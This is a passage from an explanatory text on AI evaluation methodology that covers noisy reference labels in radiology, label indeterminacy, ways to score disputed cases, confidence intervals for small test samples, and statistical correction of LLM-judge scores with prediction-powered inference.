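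A system and the reference answers are quite likely to share errors. A system trained on one group of radiologists' labels will tend to repeat their mistakes, and those mistakes will count as correct if the same group provides the reference answers. The same shadow on a scan may also mislead both an expert and a system.

Testers often recheck the cases where the system and the reference disagree. This finds some errors in the reference, but on a yes-or-no task it can only raise the system's score, because each correction turns a mismatch into a match. It also misses cases where both are wrong. Testers should therefore also check a random sample of the cases where the two agree, using a stronger source if they can.

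### Five radiology tools in one hospital

Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), describe a major US hospital that ran into these problems. For 11 months in 2019, they observed 23 managers in its radiology department, most of them also practising radiologists, who were deciding whether to adopt five AI tools. All five tools had high reported accuracy.

| Tool | Reported result | Developers' reference | Reference in the hospital's pilot |
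|---|---|---|---|
| Outlines brain tumours | 0.79 to 0.91, depending on the region | One of four experts, with a neuroradiologist's approval | One senior neuroradiologist |
| Estimates a child's bone age | 0.989 | Average of three paediatric radiologists | Average of two paediatric radiologists |
| Finds cancer on mammograms | 0.93 | Biopsy | One radiologist for at least most cases |
| Sorts chest X-rays by urgency | 0.85 to 0.97, depending on the disease | Four radiologists | Consensus of two senior radiologists |
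| Classifies lumps on breast ultrasound | 0.88 | Biopsy, or a physician's diagnosis after a year | One radiologist for most cases, biopsy or follow-up for the rest |

(The brain-tumour figures measure how well two outlines match. The others are AUCs, which measure how well a tool ranks cases.)

None of the tools met expectations in the hospital's own pilots. One manager complained that the brain-tumour tool's outline included half the scalp and left out the important parts of the tumour. The bone-age tool's estimates often differed from those of the hospital's radiologists, and a manager wondered whether it had learned a different method. Doctors estimate bone age by comparing an X-ray of the hand with pictures in a medical atlas, and different hospitals use different atlases.

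While looking for an explanation, the managers began to doubt their own reference answers too. They projected their neuroradiologist's outline of a tumour onto a screen, found patchy areas in it, and disagreed about how they would have drawn it. One said it met the department's protocol, but that the protocol might not be a good standard. A manager working on bone age admitted having no idea how good the department's experts were.

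Lebovitz and colleagues explain the disappointment by distinguishing "know-what", which people can write down as a diagnosis on a label, from "know-how", the practical skill experts use to reach a diagnosis they can rely on. A radiologist who is unsure about a mammogram compares it with the patient's earlier images, considers her history, orders an ultrasound or asks a colleague. The tools had learned from the labels alone and usually received only one or two images. The managers also discovered that the experts who labelled mammograms had looked only at the current image so that they and the software would work from the same evidence, even though ignoring the earlier images would count as malpractice in the clinic.

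The developers were asking one group of readers both to be compared with the tool and to establish the right answer. It makes sense to give the tool and the radiologists the same image for a fair comparison, but the experts who establish the right answer should have everything that could help them. A test can use separate groups for the two jobs.

The study shows clearly that a high reported accuracy can rest on reference answers that a profession would not accept in its own work, but it is weaker evidence that the tools themselves were bad. The mammogram tool's developers had used biopsies as reference answers, while the hospital mostly relied on one radiologist's opinion. Some of the tool's apparent errors in the pilot may therefore have been the radiologist's, and one manager reported many cases in which the radiologist was wrong. The paper describes the pilot results mostly in the managers'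 words, so readers cannot tell how far each tool fell short. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools*, by the same researchers, makes the slightly weaker claim that "several" of the five tools did extremely poorly.

The hospital went on exploring three of the tools anyway. The managers thought their current way of measuring brain tumours was so bad that almost anything would improve on it, and they hoped the bone-age tool would help them refine an uncertain method. Radiologists would still read every chest X-ray, so the managers could accept some false alarms from that tool as long as it did not miss urgent cases. The future of the two breast-cancer tools was less clear, because the managers could not establish what benefit would justify the risks.

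### When nobody can know the right answer

For breast cancer, the hospital could in principle have paid for a better reference, but sometimes no better reference can exist. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer, 2025) studies systems that predict whether patients in a coma after a cardiac arrest will recover. When doctors see no chance of recovery, most families choose to withdraw life support, and the patient dies, so nobody can find out whether the patient would have woken up.

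The data covered 2,676 patients from one US medical centre. The outcome was known for 1,026 of them and unknowable for the other 1,650 because doctors had withdrawn their life support. A panel of 38 leading specialists from several countries reviewed many of these cases in small online groups. After a presentation of the case and a chance to ask questions, each expert privately estimated the patient's chance of recovery on a seven-point scale. The researchers used the 1,428 cases that had estimates from three experts.

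They then built ten models that differed only in how they treated the unknown outcomes. The table shows five of them. The last column is the share of patients taken off life support whom the model gave at most a 1% chance of recovery. Doctors often use that threshold when deciding whether to continue treatment.

| Treatment of unknown outcomes | What it assumes | At most a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
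| Count them all as "no recovery" | The doctors were always right | 52.0% |
| Leave them out | The remaining patients are similar enough | 30.1% |
| Copy the outcome of the most similar known patient | The measure of similarity is the right one | 23.4% |
| Use all three experts' estimates | Each estimate deserves equal weight | 6.7% |
| Use the most optimistic estimate | The optimist is right | 0.6% |

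The ten models had nearly identical AUCs (0.921 to 0.927) on the patients with known outcomes, so a tester who had only those patients would have no reason to prefer one model to another. But for 323 of the 1,650 other patients (19.6%), at least one model predicted a chance of recovery of 1% or less while another predicted more than 10%. The models also ranked patients differently, so raising or lowering all of one model's predictions would not make it agree with the others.

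Some of the spread probably comes from how the researchers converted ratings to numbers. They used the top of each range, so "very small chance", which meant 1% to 5%, became 5%. This raises the predictions of the models that used the panel and pushes some patients over the 1% threshold. But the models that didn't use the panel also ranged from 23.4% to 52.0%, so the main finding does not depend on this choice.

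Schoeffer and colleagues call the problem "label indeterminacy", meaning that some answers are unknowable and there is no principled way to choose among methods of filling them in. It also affects lending, where a bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. A system's accuracy on past borrowers is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy on applicants the bank turned down. Consulting more experts would not solve this, because they would only add opinions about loans that were never made. The researchers recommend having the system predict something else that people can check and that would still help them decide. An organisation that keeps the original task should claim validation only for the kinds of cases whose outcomes it knows.

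### Three ways to score disputed cases

Most disputed cases are less extreme than this, and the team still has to score the system on them. It can use the majority's answer, use the share of experts who gave each answer, or report the disputed cases separately.

Majority vote is the simplest and most common method. Elangovan and colleagues offer a way to work out what score an expert could expect under it. If a panel splits three to two on a case, another expert with similar training has about a 60% chance of siding with the majority. An expert's expected accuracy on a whole test set is therefore the average size of the majority. Suppose five radiologists are unanimous on 60 scans out of 100, split four to one on 25, and split three to two on 15:

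expected accuracy = 0.60 × 1.0 + 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.6 = 0.89

A hospital that required 95% accuracy against this reference would be asking for more than its own radiologists could typically achieve. A system could still exceed 89%, because it may learn what most radiologists would say without picking up any one radiologist's quirks, and so predict the majority better than a typical panel member does.

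When experts split almost evenly, scoring against the majority's answer barely separates an expert from someone guessing at random. Elangovan and colleagues demonstrated this with 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had labelled. They compared three other radiologists with general-purpose AI models, including Gemini 3, which Google has since replaced. One task was to say whether the image showed a support device, such as a tube or a pacemaker. On the 345 images where the panel was unanimous, the radiologists matched the panel's answer 98% of the time and Gemini 3 only 72%. On the 50 images where the panel split three to two, the radiologists matched the majority 67% of the time and Gemini 3 62%. A test made up mostly of disputed images would have made a weak model look almost as good as a radiologist.

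The example of enlarged hearts looks even more striking but is less reliable. On all 500 images, Gemini 3 had an F1 score of 0.66 and the radiologists had 0.68. On the unanimous images, Gemini 3 had 0.35 and the radiologists had 0.70. But only about six of the unanimous images showed an enlarged heart, so a few different answers could have changed the scores on them considerably.

The researchers also analysed about 200,000 German breast screenings. They had no radiologists outside the panel for these, so they used a randomly chosen panel member's answer as the human comparison. When the panel agreed, that answer was bound to score 100%, so results on those cases cannot measure how much a doctor would have outperformed the AI. A fair comparison needs readers who did not vote on the reference answers.

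The second method, vote shares, gives the system credit equal to the proportion of experts who agree with it. If three of five call a scan urgent, the answer "urgent" earns 0.6 and "not urgent" earns 0.4. This keeps information that majority vote discards, and the system loses little for agreeing with the minority in a close case. But a vote share measures expert opinion, which may differ from the probability that the answer is right. If four radiologists miss a faint bleed and one sees it, a system that also detects it earns only 0.2.

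Separate reporting gives one score for the cases on which the experts agreed and another for those on which they did not. Suppose a panel of five is unanimous on 70 cases and splits three to two on 30, and two systems take the test:

| | Majority vote | Vote shares | Unanimous cases | Disputed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 87% | 84.6% | 69 of 70 | 18 of 30 |
| System B | 87% | 79.0% | 62 of 70 | 25 of 30 |

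The two systems score equally when graded by majority vote, but system B made eight mistakes that every expert would have recognised, while system A made only one. System B made up the difference on cases where two in five experts would have called its answers wrong. Scoring by vote share puts system A ahead without showing why. Reporting the unanimous and disputed cases separately shows this difference, which makes system A the better choice for most uses.

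Separate reporting is therefore the most informative of the three, and a team that has kept the individual votes needs no further data to do it. As a rule of thumb, Elangovan and colleagues recommend it whenever the overall score is below about 80%. Systems A and B both scored 87%, so a team that followed this rule strictly would have missed the difference between them. The researchers also recommend reporting the number of experts per case, and the number of cases and share of positives in each group.

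Some teams go further and drop the disputed cases. This usually raises the score, but the system will still encounter such cases in use. These teams also assume that experts are right whenever they agree. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that nobody can verify this when the outcome is unknowable. Experts can even agree unanimously by chance, since five experts who each answered by tossing a coin would all give the same answer one time in 16.

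The hospital could instead set a different requirement for each group. The system would have to meet the 95% recall threshold on unanimous scans. Calling either answer wrong on a disputed scan would be arbitrary, but a scan that some radiologists consider urgent deserves a prompt look, so the hospital could require the system to move most disputed scans to the front of the queue. As with other subgroup thresholds, each group would need enough cases of its own.

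## Judging a system on a small test sample

Careful reference answers are expensive, so many organisations have to judge a system on a few dozen or a few hundred of them. That is sometimes enough. For example, a system that gets 20 of 50 cases right clearly falls short of a 90% threshold. Judging from a small sample is harder when the result is close to the threshold or when the errors that matter are rare.

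### What a few dozen cases can show

Suppose a system gets 45 of 50 cases right, or 90%. The textbook 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured share p, where the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n) and n is the number of cases. Here the interval runs from 81.7% to 98.3%.

This formula is unreliable on small tests. If the system gets all 50 cases right, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that 50 cases can prove the system perfect. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of tests with a known true rate. With 100 cases, the textbook 95% intervals contained that rate 92.5% of the time.

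One of the replacements they recommend is the Wilson interval. It contains every true rate that would make the measured result unsurprising, meaning within 1.96 standard errors. The difference is that the standard error comes from the candidate rate and not from the measured one, so it does not vanish when the system makes no errors. The formula, with z = 1.96, is:

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

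If a system gets 45 of 50 test cases right, the Wilson interval for its accuracy runs from 78.6% to 95.7%. The table shows how the interval narrows as the number of cases grows, and what a result with no errors can establish.

| Test cases | Wilson interval if the system gets 90% right | Highest plausible error rate if it makes no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 69.9% to 97.2% | 13.9% |
| 50 | 78.6% to 95.7% | 5.8% |
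| 100 | 82.6% to 94.5% | 3.0% |
| 200 | 85.1% to 93.4% | 1.5% |
| 400 | 86.7% to 92.6% | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 88.0% to 91.7% | 0.3% |

Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many cases.

The last column follows from the zero-failure rule. If the true error rate is e, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − e)ⁿ. This chance drops to 5% when e is roughly 3/n, which is the rule's upper limit for the error rate. Testers therefore need 299 cases without an error to show with 95% confidence that a system errs on at most 1% of cases, and 2,995 to show that it errs on at most 0.1%.

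A system fails the 299-case test if it makes a single error, so even a system with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, has only a 22% chance of passing. Allowing one error requires 473 cases for the same limit, and allowing two requires 628.

Testers should therefore work out in advance how likely a good system is to pass. The hospital requires the lower end of the interval for recall to be at least 95%. With 400 urgent scans, a system can miss at most 11, and one with a true recall of 97.5% would pass only about 70% of the time. With 800, the limit is 27, and the same system would pass about 95% of the time. The hospital sees ten urgent scans a day, so the larger test requires collecting and labelling another 40 days of scans.

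The hospital's criterion also does not specify which formula to use for the confidence interval. A system that missed 5 of 200 urgent scans failed because the lower bound of its Wilson interval was 94.3%. The textbook formula gives a lower bound of 95.3%, so a supplier using it could have claimed a pass.

### The capability index and the cargo deck

In February 2026 Albertini and colleagues published a complete procedure for this kind of decision, which they call Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness. It has four steps:

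1. Stakeholders set the threshold, which the method calls a specification limit.
2. Domain experts name characteristics that may affect the system, such as region or type of transaction. Testers find out how common each one is and draw cases at random from each group.
3. Testers compute a confidence interval by bootstrapping. From the n test results, they draw n at random with replacement, so that some cases appear twice and others not at all, and recalculate the measure. They do this 1,000 times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the answers.
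4. Testers calculate a capability index, which adapts a measure from factory quality control.

For a requirement with a minimum, the index is:

index = (mean − threshold) / (mean − lower end of the interval)

An index below 1 is "unacceptable", 1 is the minimum acceptable value, and anything above 2 is "excellent". The index exceeds 1 exactly when the lower end of the interval is above the threshold, so for a pass-or-fail decision it provides no information beyond the interval.

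The cargo-deck system had to give an estimate inside the expert's range for at least 70% of photographs. It did so for 35 of 42, or 83.3%. The bootstrap gave a mean of 83.4% and an interval from 71.4% to 92.9%, so the index was 13.4 / 12.0, or 1.12. (The paper prints the fraction upside down here, but its result comes from the correct version.) Albertini and colleagues concluded that the company could consider deploying the system, but should keep monitoring it because the margin was small.

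Other standard methods give different answers for the same 35 photographs:

| Method, at 95% confidence | Lower limit | Meets 70%? |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap, two-sided | 71.4% | Yes |
| Wilson, two-sided | 69.4% | No |
| Exact binomial, two-sided | 68.6% | No |
| Wilson, one-sided | 71.9% | Yes |
| Exact binomial, one-sided | 71.0% | Yes |

With the two-sided Wilson limit, the index falls to 0.96 and the system becomes "unacceptable".

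A two-sided 95% interval leaves a 2.5% risk of error at each end. A one-sided limit puts the whole 5% at the lower end, so it is less strict about the minimum. Since the deck requirement sets only a minimum, a one-sided test is a natural choice. But it doubles the chance of approving a system whose true rate is exactly 70%, from 2.5% to 5%, and the stakeholders might not accept that. If they do, the exact one-sided limit is safer than the one-sided Wilson limit, which is systematically biased, as Webber (2012) points out in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*.

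The system would have failed by all five methods with 34 correct photographs and passed by all five with 36, but with 35 the verdict depends on the method. The team therefore has to fix the method, the confidence level, the number of sides and the threshold before the test. It should also fix the number of cases. Webber warns that stopping as soon as the result reaches a target can bias the result, and a team that adds photographs until the system passes is stopping in this way.

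The index can also rise just because the test is larger. Its denominator describes uncertainty about an average, which shrinks as the test grows. In a factory, the denominator describes the spread in the product, which stays about the same however many parts the inspectors measure. If the deck system had got 140 of 168 photographs right, its accuracy would still be 83.3%, but its index would be well above 2, moving it from barely acceptable to "excellent" without any improvement in the system. Albertini and colleagues read the wide interval as a sign that the model is unstable, but it is mostly a result of testing on only 42 photographs.

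### Why the bootstrap struggles below 100 cases

The bootstrap can only resample the results a team already has. If a system gets 20 out of 20 right, every resample is also perfect, so the interval runs from 100% to 100% and the capability index can't be calculated because its denominator is zero.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, used simulations published in September to measure how unreliable confidence intervals can be on small test samples. The simulations covered 12 true pass rates, from 2% to 98%, and small samples from real benchmarks. The table shows how often intervals meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time did so on pass-or-fail data.

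| Test cases | Bootstrap, simulated | Bootstrap, real data | Wilson, simulated | Wilson, real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69.4% | 85.5% | 95.6% | 96.1% |
| 30 | 79.7% | 90.9% | 95.9% | 95.6% |
| 50 | 87.8% | 93.6% | 95.2% | 95.8% |
| 100 | 91.4% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 96.2% |

Across all the simulated data, the bootstrap interval contained the true pass rate 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 95.3% for the Wilson interval. In the worst combination of pass rate and test size, the bootstrap interval contained the true rate only 16.6% of the time, while the Wilson interval did so at least 90.8% of the time in every combination. Arawjo strongly advises against using bootstrap intervals for tests with fewer than 100 items.

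This advice may be stricter than necessary for a system that is right about 80% of the time, like the one on the cargo deck, because the simulated average gives a lot of weight to extreme pass rates, where the bootstrap does worst. But organisations mostly want to release systems that are right nearly all the time, so they care most about the extreme rates, and the Wilson interval is also less work than the bootstrap. The Wilson interval does not apply to scores on a scale, such as rubric totals. For these, Arawjo recommends a t-interval on a transformed scale.

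Albertini and colleagues presented their method to four AI practitioners, two of whom worked on the systems in the study. Bootstrapping was the only step that all four strongly agreed was suitable. This is good evidence that practitioners are comfortable with bootstrapping, though the simulations suggest they trust it too much.

Arawjo's evalstats software prints no statistics for fewer than 15 items. The same minimum applies to expert labels used to correct a model judge, though at least 30 are recommended. The floor of 15 is a convention, since the Wilson interval is as reliable at 15 cases as at 100, though very wide. A system that gets 15 out of 15 right could still plausibly be wrong on 18% of cases.

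Small tests are also unreliable for choosing between versions of a system. Arawjo compared eight prompts for a model that sorts support tickets, using 120 tickets to establish which prompts were best. Picking the top scorer on 20 random tickets would have meant choosing a worse prompt 43% of the time. A calibrated comparison ruled out even the worst prompt in only 3% of the 20-ticket tests, compared with 97% of the 80-ticket tests.

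### The fraud filter's puzzling interval

The fraud filter was tested on a large sample. It caught 8,951 of 9,033 frauds, a recall of 99.1% against a threshold of 98%. Albertini and colleagues report an interval from 98.55% to 99.67% and an index of 1.98, just short of "excellent".

This interval is 1.12 percentage points wide. If the 9,033 frauds were independent, it should run from about 98.87% to 99.27%, a width of 0.39 points. The printed interval is nearly three times as wide, about what one would expect from 1,100 frauds. According to the paper, each resample was as large as the original test set, which should have produced the narrower interval. The paper does not explain the difference, and outsiders cannot check because the data are private. The team may have resampled whole cards instead of single payments, because several frauds on one stolen card are not independent, but the paper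 does not mention this. The filter passes with either interval, and its index would be about 5 with the narrower one.

A more serious problem is that the index covers only recall, so it doesn't reflect the filter's 10,365 false alarms or its precision of only 46%. When interviewees raised a similar point, Albertini and colleagues replied that testers can calculate an index for each of several measures and base the decision on the lowest. That works only if the stakeholders have also set a limit on false alarms.

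### Why rare misses are the hardest to count

The fraud team had a label for every transaction. Most teams have to pay for labels one by one, and rare misses are then the hardest thing to measure. Suppose a system screens 10,000 cases and flags 500 of them. An expert checks 100 random flags and finds that 80 are right, then checks 100 random cases that the system did not flag and finds two misses. The estimates are:

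- correct flags: 500 × 0.80 = 400
- misses: 9,500 × 0.02 = 190
- recall: 400 / (400 + 190) = 68%

Almost all the uncertainty comes from the two misses. If the expert had found one miss instead of two, the estimated recall would be 81%, and with three it would be 58%. The exact 95% interval for 2 in 100 runs from 0.24% to 7.0%, so there could be between 23 and about 670 misses among the 9,500 cases. Recall could therefore be anywhere from 37% to 95%, even if the 400 correct flags were known for certain. The Wilson interval gives 38% to 88%, which is hardly more useful.

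Webber studied this problem in legal search, where a party to a lawsuit has to find the relevant documents among millions. Someone who reports only the estimate has a perverse incentive to check fewer cases. If the expert in the example had checked only 20 unflagged cases, there would have been a two-in-three chance of finding no misses and estimating recall at 100%.

The recall estimate also tends to be too high. In one of Webber's scenarios, with 100 labels from each group, the true recall was 25% but the estimates averaged 31%. At a 2009 legal search competition, one team's recall was estimated at 78%. The usual approximation gave an interval that reached 107%, which is impossible, while Webber's recommended method gave 45% to 93%. That method simulates many plausible totals of relevant documents in each group, based on the sample, and calculates recall for each combination.

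Moving labels from flagged to unflagged cases narrows the interval for recall but makes precision less certain. Webber found that using 20% of the labels on flagged cases and 80% on the rest gave close to the narrowest interval for recall in a range of scenarios. Adding more labels also narrows the interval, but slowly. If the expert checked 400 unflagged cases and found eight misses, the interval for recall would still be about 52% to 83%.

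Wrong labels distort this estimate too, as they did for the head scans. If the expert mislabeled 1% of the correctly unflagged cases as misses, this would add about 93 false misses to the estimate and lower the estimated recall from 68% to 59%. A second expert should check every miss that the first one reports.

### Stratified and targeted sampling

Testers can learn more from the same number of labels by sampling more heavily where misses are likely. Suppose the system gives each case a score, and the expert divides the 9,500 unflagged cases into the 1,500 that came closest to being flagged and the other 8,000. The expert labels 200 cases from each group and finds 20 misses in the first and one in the second.

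The expert then has to weight each miss by the number of cases its label represents, which is 7.5 in the first group and 40 in the second. The estimate is 20 × 7.5 + 1 × 40 = 190 misses, and recall is again 68%. Without this weighting, the expert would extrapolate from 21 misses in 400 labels to about 500 misses among the 9,500 cases, and would estimate recall at 44%.

*Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016) gives the general formula for the variance, which is the square of the standard error:

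variance of the estimate = Σ Wₖ² × (variance of the estimate within group k)

Wₖ is group k's share of all the cases. If the true miss rates are 10% and 0.5%, the standard error of the estimated number of misses is about 51. A simple random sample of 400 would have a standard error of about 67 and would need around 680 labels to match the stratified sample. The gain is limited because one miss in the large group still changes the estimated total by 40.

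Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, tested stratified sampling on 1.7 million online comments, about 6% of them toxic. They built a simple keyword filter that classified nearly 95% of the comments correctly but caught only 33% of the toxic ones. They wanted to estimate how many toxic comments the filter had let through, to within 20% of the true figure. To do this, they trained a second classifier to score the comments the filter had let through, sorted them by score into groups of equal size, and sampled from each group. The best design needed up to 50% fewer labels than simple random sampling.

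They advise labeling a few cases in every group first, then using most of the remaining labels where the answers vary. A group needs few labels if nearly all its comments are harmless or nearly all are toxic. If there are too many groups, the pilot takes too many labels. A poor second classifier saves fewer labels, but even an unfair one doesn't bias the result, because people still decide what is toxic and the weights correct for the sampling.

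Targeted sampling picks cases where experts expect the system to have trouble. One practitioner whom Albertini and colleagues interviewed wanted extra fraud cases in the test because fraud keeps changing. For the cargo deck, a team could collect 50 photographs with fog on the camera. If the system fails on 15 of them, the team can estimate a 30% failure rate for foggy photographs only. To include that result in an overall figure, the team has to know what share of all photographs have fog. If someone picked the photographs because they looked difficult, weighting cannot correct for that, and the team should report the result separately.

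Another practitioner pointed out that stratifying cannot fix a pool of cases that does not represent reality. The deck test may have had this problem. Experts considered the 42 photographs typical, but the paper names no groups and does not say how the photographs were chosen.

### When cases share a source

The formulas so far treat every case as independent, but photographs from the same deck share a camera, a floor colour and often the weather. If the system performs badly on one of them, it will probably perform badly on the others.

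Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation ρ, which is 0 if cases from one source are no more alike than any others and 1 if they are interchangeable. With m cases per source, the variance of the result grows by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Suppose, for illustration, that the 42 photographs came from seven decks, six from each, and that ρ is 0.2. The design effect is then 2, so the photographs give as much information as 21 independent ones. The two-sided Wilson interval would start at 63% and the one-sided limit would be 66%, so the deck system would fail by either method.

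One of the benchmarks in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) contains school maths problems, with many variants of each template that differ only in details. When a test used 100 problems from 100 templates, a model's score varied from test to test with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. When the 100 problems were instead ten variants of each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. Ordinary confidence intervals were no wider for this second kind of test, and contained the true score only about half the time.

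Tasks from the same source are not always so similar. Qiu also examined a benchmark of software repairs from 12 projects, where ρ was only about 0.04, and 40 tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random.

Testers can estimate the effect of shared sources by resampling whole sources instead of single cases, but this doesn't work when every case comes from one source. In Qiu's test of 40 repairs from one project, the intervals never contained the true score. More tasks from the same project would not have helped, because they can't show how projects differ.

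The same is true of hospitals. If the head-scan system finds 390 of 400 urgent scans at one hospital, that is good evidence of how it performs with that hospital's scanners and patients. This is enough for the managers there to decide whether to use it on their own wards. It is much weaker evidence for a supplier's claim of 95% recall at hospitals in general. Even with a ρ of 0.05, 400 urgent scans from one hospital provide about as much evidence for that general claim as 19 independent scans, while 20 scans from each of 20 hospitals provide about as much as 205.

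A second hospital could use a supplier's results at several other hospitals to estimate how much recall tends to vary between sites, and so how far to trust a figure from elsewhere. The supplier would have to report those results hospital by hospital. In Qiu's study of software repairs, the results of ten earlier systems were similarly enough to predict how much a typical new system's score would vary when the tasks came from only a few projects. The second hospital would still have to label some of its own scans to find out its own recall.

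## Combining a few expert labels with many model judgements

Expert labels are scarce, but a model judge can mark thousands of outputs in a night. Suppose the law firm requires at least 85% of its system's memos to pass the rubric, and a judge passes 90% of the 1,000 memos it marks. The standard confidence interval, 88% to 92%, is entirely above 85%, but it accounts only for chance in which memos the judge marked. It does not account for the judge's mistakes, and marking more memos would not reduce the judge's error rate.

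### Subtracting the judge's average error

The firm can measure those mistakes on a small sample and remove them from the total:

1. The judge marks a large number of memos.
2. Lawyers mark a small random sample of memos from the same source, without seeing the judge's verdicts.
3. The judge marks that sample too, and the testers work out how far its pass rate is from the lawyers'.
4. The testers subtract this difference from the judge's pass rate on the large set.

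Suppose the lawyers mark 100 further memos:

| | Judge: pass | Judge: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers: pass | 78 | 2 | 80 |
| Lawyers: fail | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

The judge passed 88 memos and the lawyers 80, so the judge's pass rate is 8 points too high. Subtracting 8 points from 90% gives 82%.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, gave this approach its name and showed how to calculate valid confidence intervals for it. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) estimates a quantity from a model's predictions on many cases, corrected by the errors the model makes on a few cases with known answers. For an average, the estimate is:

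estimate = (1/N) Σ f(x̃ⱼ) − (1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)

Here f is the judge's verdict (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail) and y is the expert's. The first sum covers the N outputs that only the judge marked, and the second covers the n outputs that both marked. The variance is:

variance = σ²(f − y)/n + σ²(f)/N

σ²(f − y) is the variance of the judge's errors, and σ²(f) is the variance of its verdicts. For the memos, these are 0.1136 and 0.09. The variance of the estimate is therefore 0.1136/100 + 0.09/1,000, which gives a standard error of 3.5 points and a 95% interval from 75% to 89%. The required 85% lies inside the interval, so the firm has not established that the system meets the requirement. It has not established that the system falls short either.

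The method gives an unbiased estimate however bad the judge is, although a poor judge widens the interval. But it assumes that the labelled memos are a random sample from the same source as the others, and that nobody used their labels to build the judge. It also treats the lawyers' verdicts as correct, so it can't remove a mistake that the lawyers share with the judge.

### Correcting by sensitivity and specificity

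Rogan and Gladen published an older correction in 1978 for disease screening, where a test misses some patients and wrongly flags some healthy people. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend it for model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. It uses the judge's sensitivity (here the share of good memos that it passes, 78/80 or 97.5%) and its specificity (the share of bad memos that it fails, 10/20 or 50%).

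If the true pass rate is θ, the judge passes a share p of all outputs, made up of good outputs rightly passed and bad ones wrongly passed:

p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.90 + 0.50 − 1) / (0.975 + 0.50 − 1) ≈ 84%

PPI gave 82% from the same data. The judge passed 90% of the large set but only 88% of the labelled sample, and the two methods treat that gap differently. PPI adds the 2 points directly to the lawyers' 80%. Rogan–Gladen adjusts for this judge's weak response to quality. The judge's pass rate rises by only 0.475 points when the true pass rate rises by one point, so a 2-point gap implies that the true pass rate is about 4.2 points higher in the large set than in the labelled sample.

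All these methods can therefore take the same form:

estimate = experts' pass rate on the sample + weight × (judge's pass rate on the large set − judge's pass rate on the sample)

PPI uses a weight of 1. *PPI++* (2023) introduced a tuned version that chooses the weight to minimise the variance. Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that Rogan–Gladen corresponds to a weight of 1/J, where J is Youden's J, defined as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. J is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for a judge that guesses, and 0.475 for the memo judge.

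| Method | Weight | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' 100 labels alone | 0 | 80% | 72% to 88% |
| Tuned PPI | 0.65 | 81% | 75% to 88% |
| PPI | 1 | 82% | 75% to 89% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 2.1 | 84% | 74% to 94% |

None of these establishes 85%. Rogan–Gladen has a wider interval than the lawyers' labels alone, mainly because dividing by J magnifies every error. The specificity estimate it uses also rests on only 20 bad memos, so the true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%.

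### Why the expert labels still set the limit

The 1,000 judged memos narrow the interval only slightly, from 7.8 points on either side with the lawyers' labels alone to 6.9 with PPI. Judging a million memos would narrow it only to 6.6, because the uncertainty about the judge's errors would remain. If the lawyers marked another 100 memos instead, the interval would narrow to about 5.0.

Arawjo expresses the gain from a judge as an effective number of expert labels:

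effective labels = n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

Here N is the total number of outputs, including the n labelled ones, and ρ² is the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. For the memos ρ² is about 0.34, so with tuned PPI the 100 labels are worth about 145 labels, or about 152 if the number of judged memos were unlimited.

A search team at Amazon found a similar limit. Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimated what share of the top four search results were relevant, using 30 queries labelled by humans and 60,000 judged by a model. Adding the model's judgements reduced the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50 percentage points, about as much as labelling 18 more queries would. Judging only 3,000 queries instead of 60,000 gave almost the same result.

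Even a modest gain can help with a practical decision. The same team used 100 human labels, which took experts two hours, and 8,400 model judgements to rank three versions of a live search system. The judge's raw scores were too high for all three versions and did not distinguish between them. The corrected scores produced a ranking that a live experiment confirmed, and the best version raised daily sales by about 4%. This was one experiment with three candidates, so the agreement could be partly luck.

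### Which correction is more precise

If the labelled outputs are a random sample of the outputs under test, PPI is a better choice than Rogan–Gladen. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that PPI has lower variance in large samples for any imperfect judge that does better than guessing. They also showed that, for pass-or-fail verdicts, no standard estimator has lower variance than tuned PPI.

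They then tested the methods on people's choices between pairs of chatbot replies, treating 10% of the choices as labelled. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide for tuned PPI and 35 to 44 for plain PPI. The Rogan–Gladen intervals were almost useless, at 76 to 96 points wide. But applying the textbook formula to the 41 to 49 human labels alone would have given intervals only about 23 to 26 points wide. The judges were weak, with a J between 0.14 and 0.46, and seem to have added nothing in this test.

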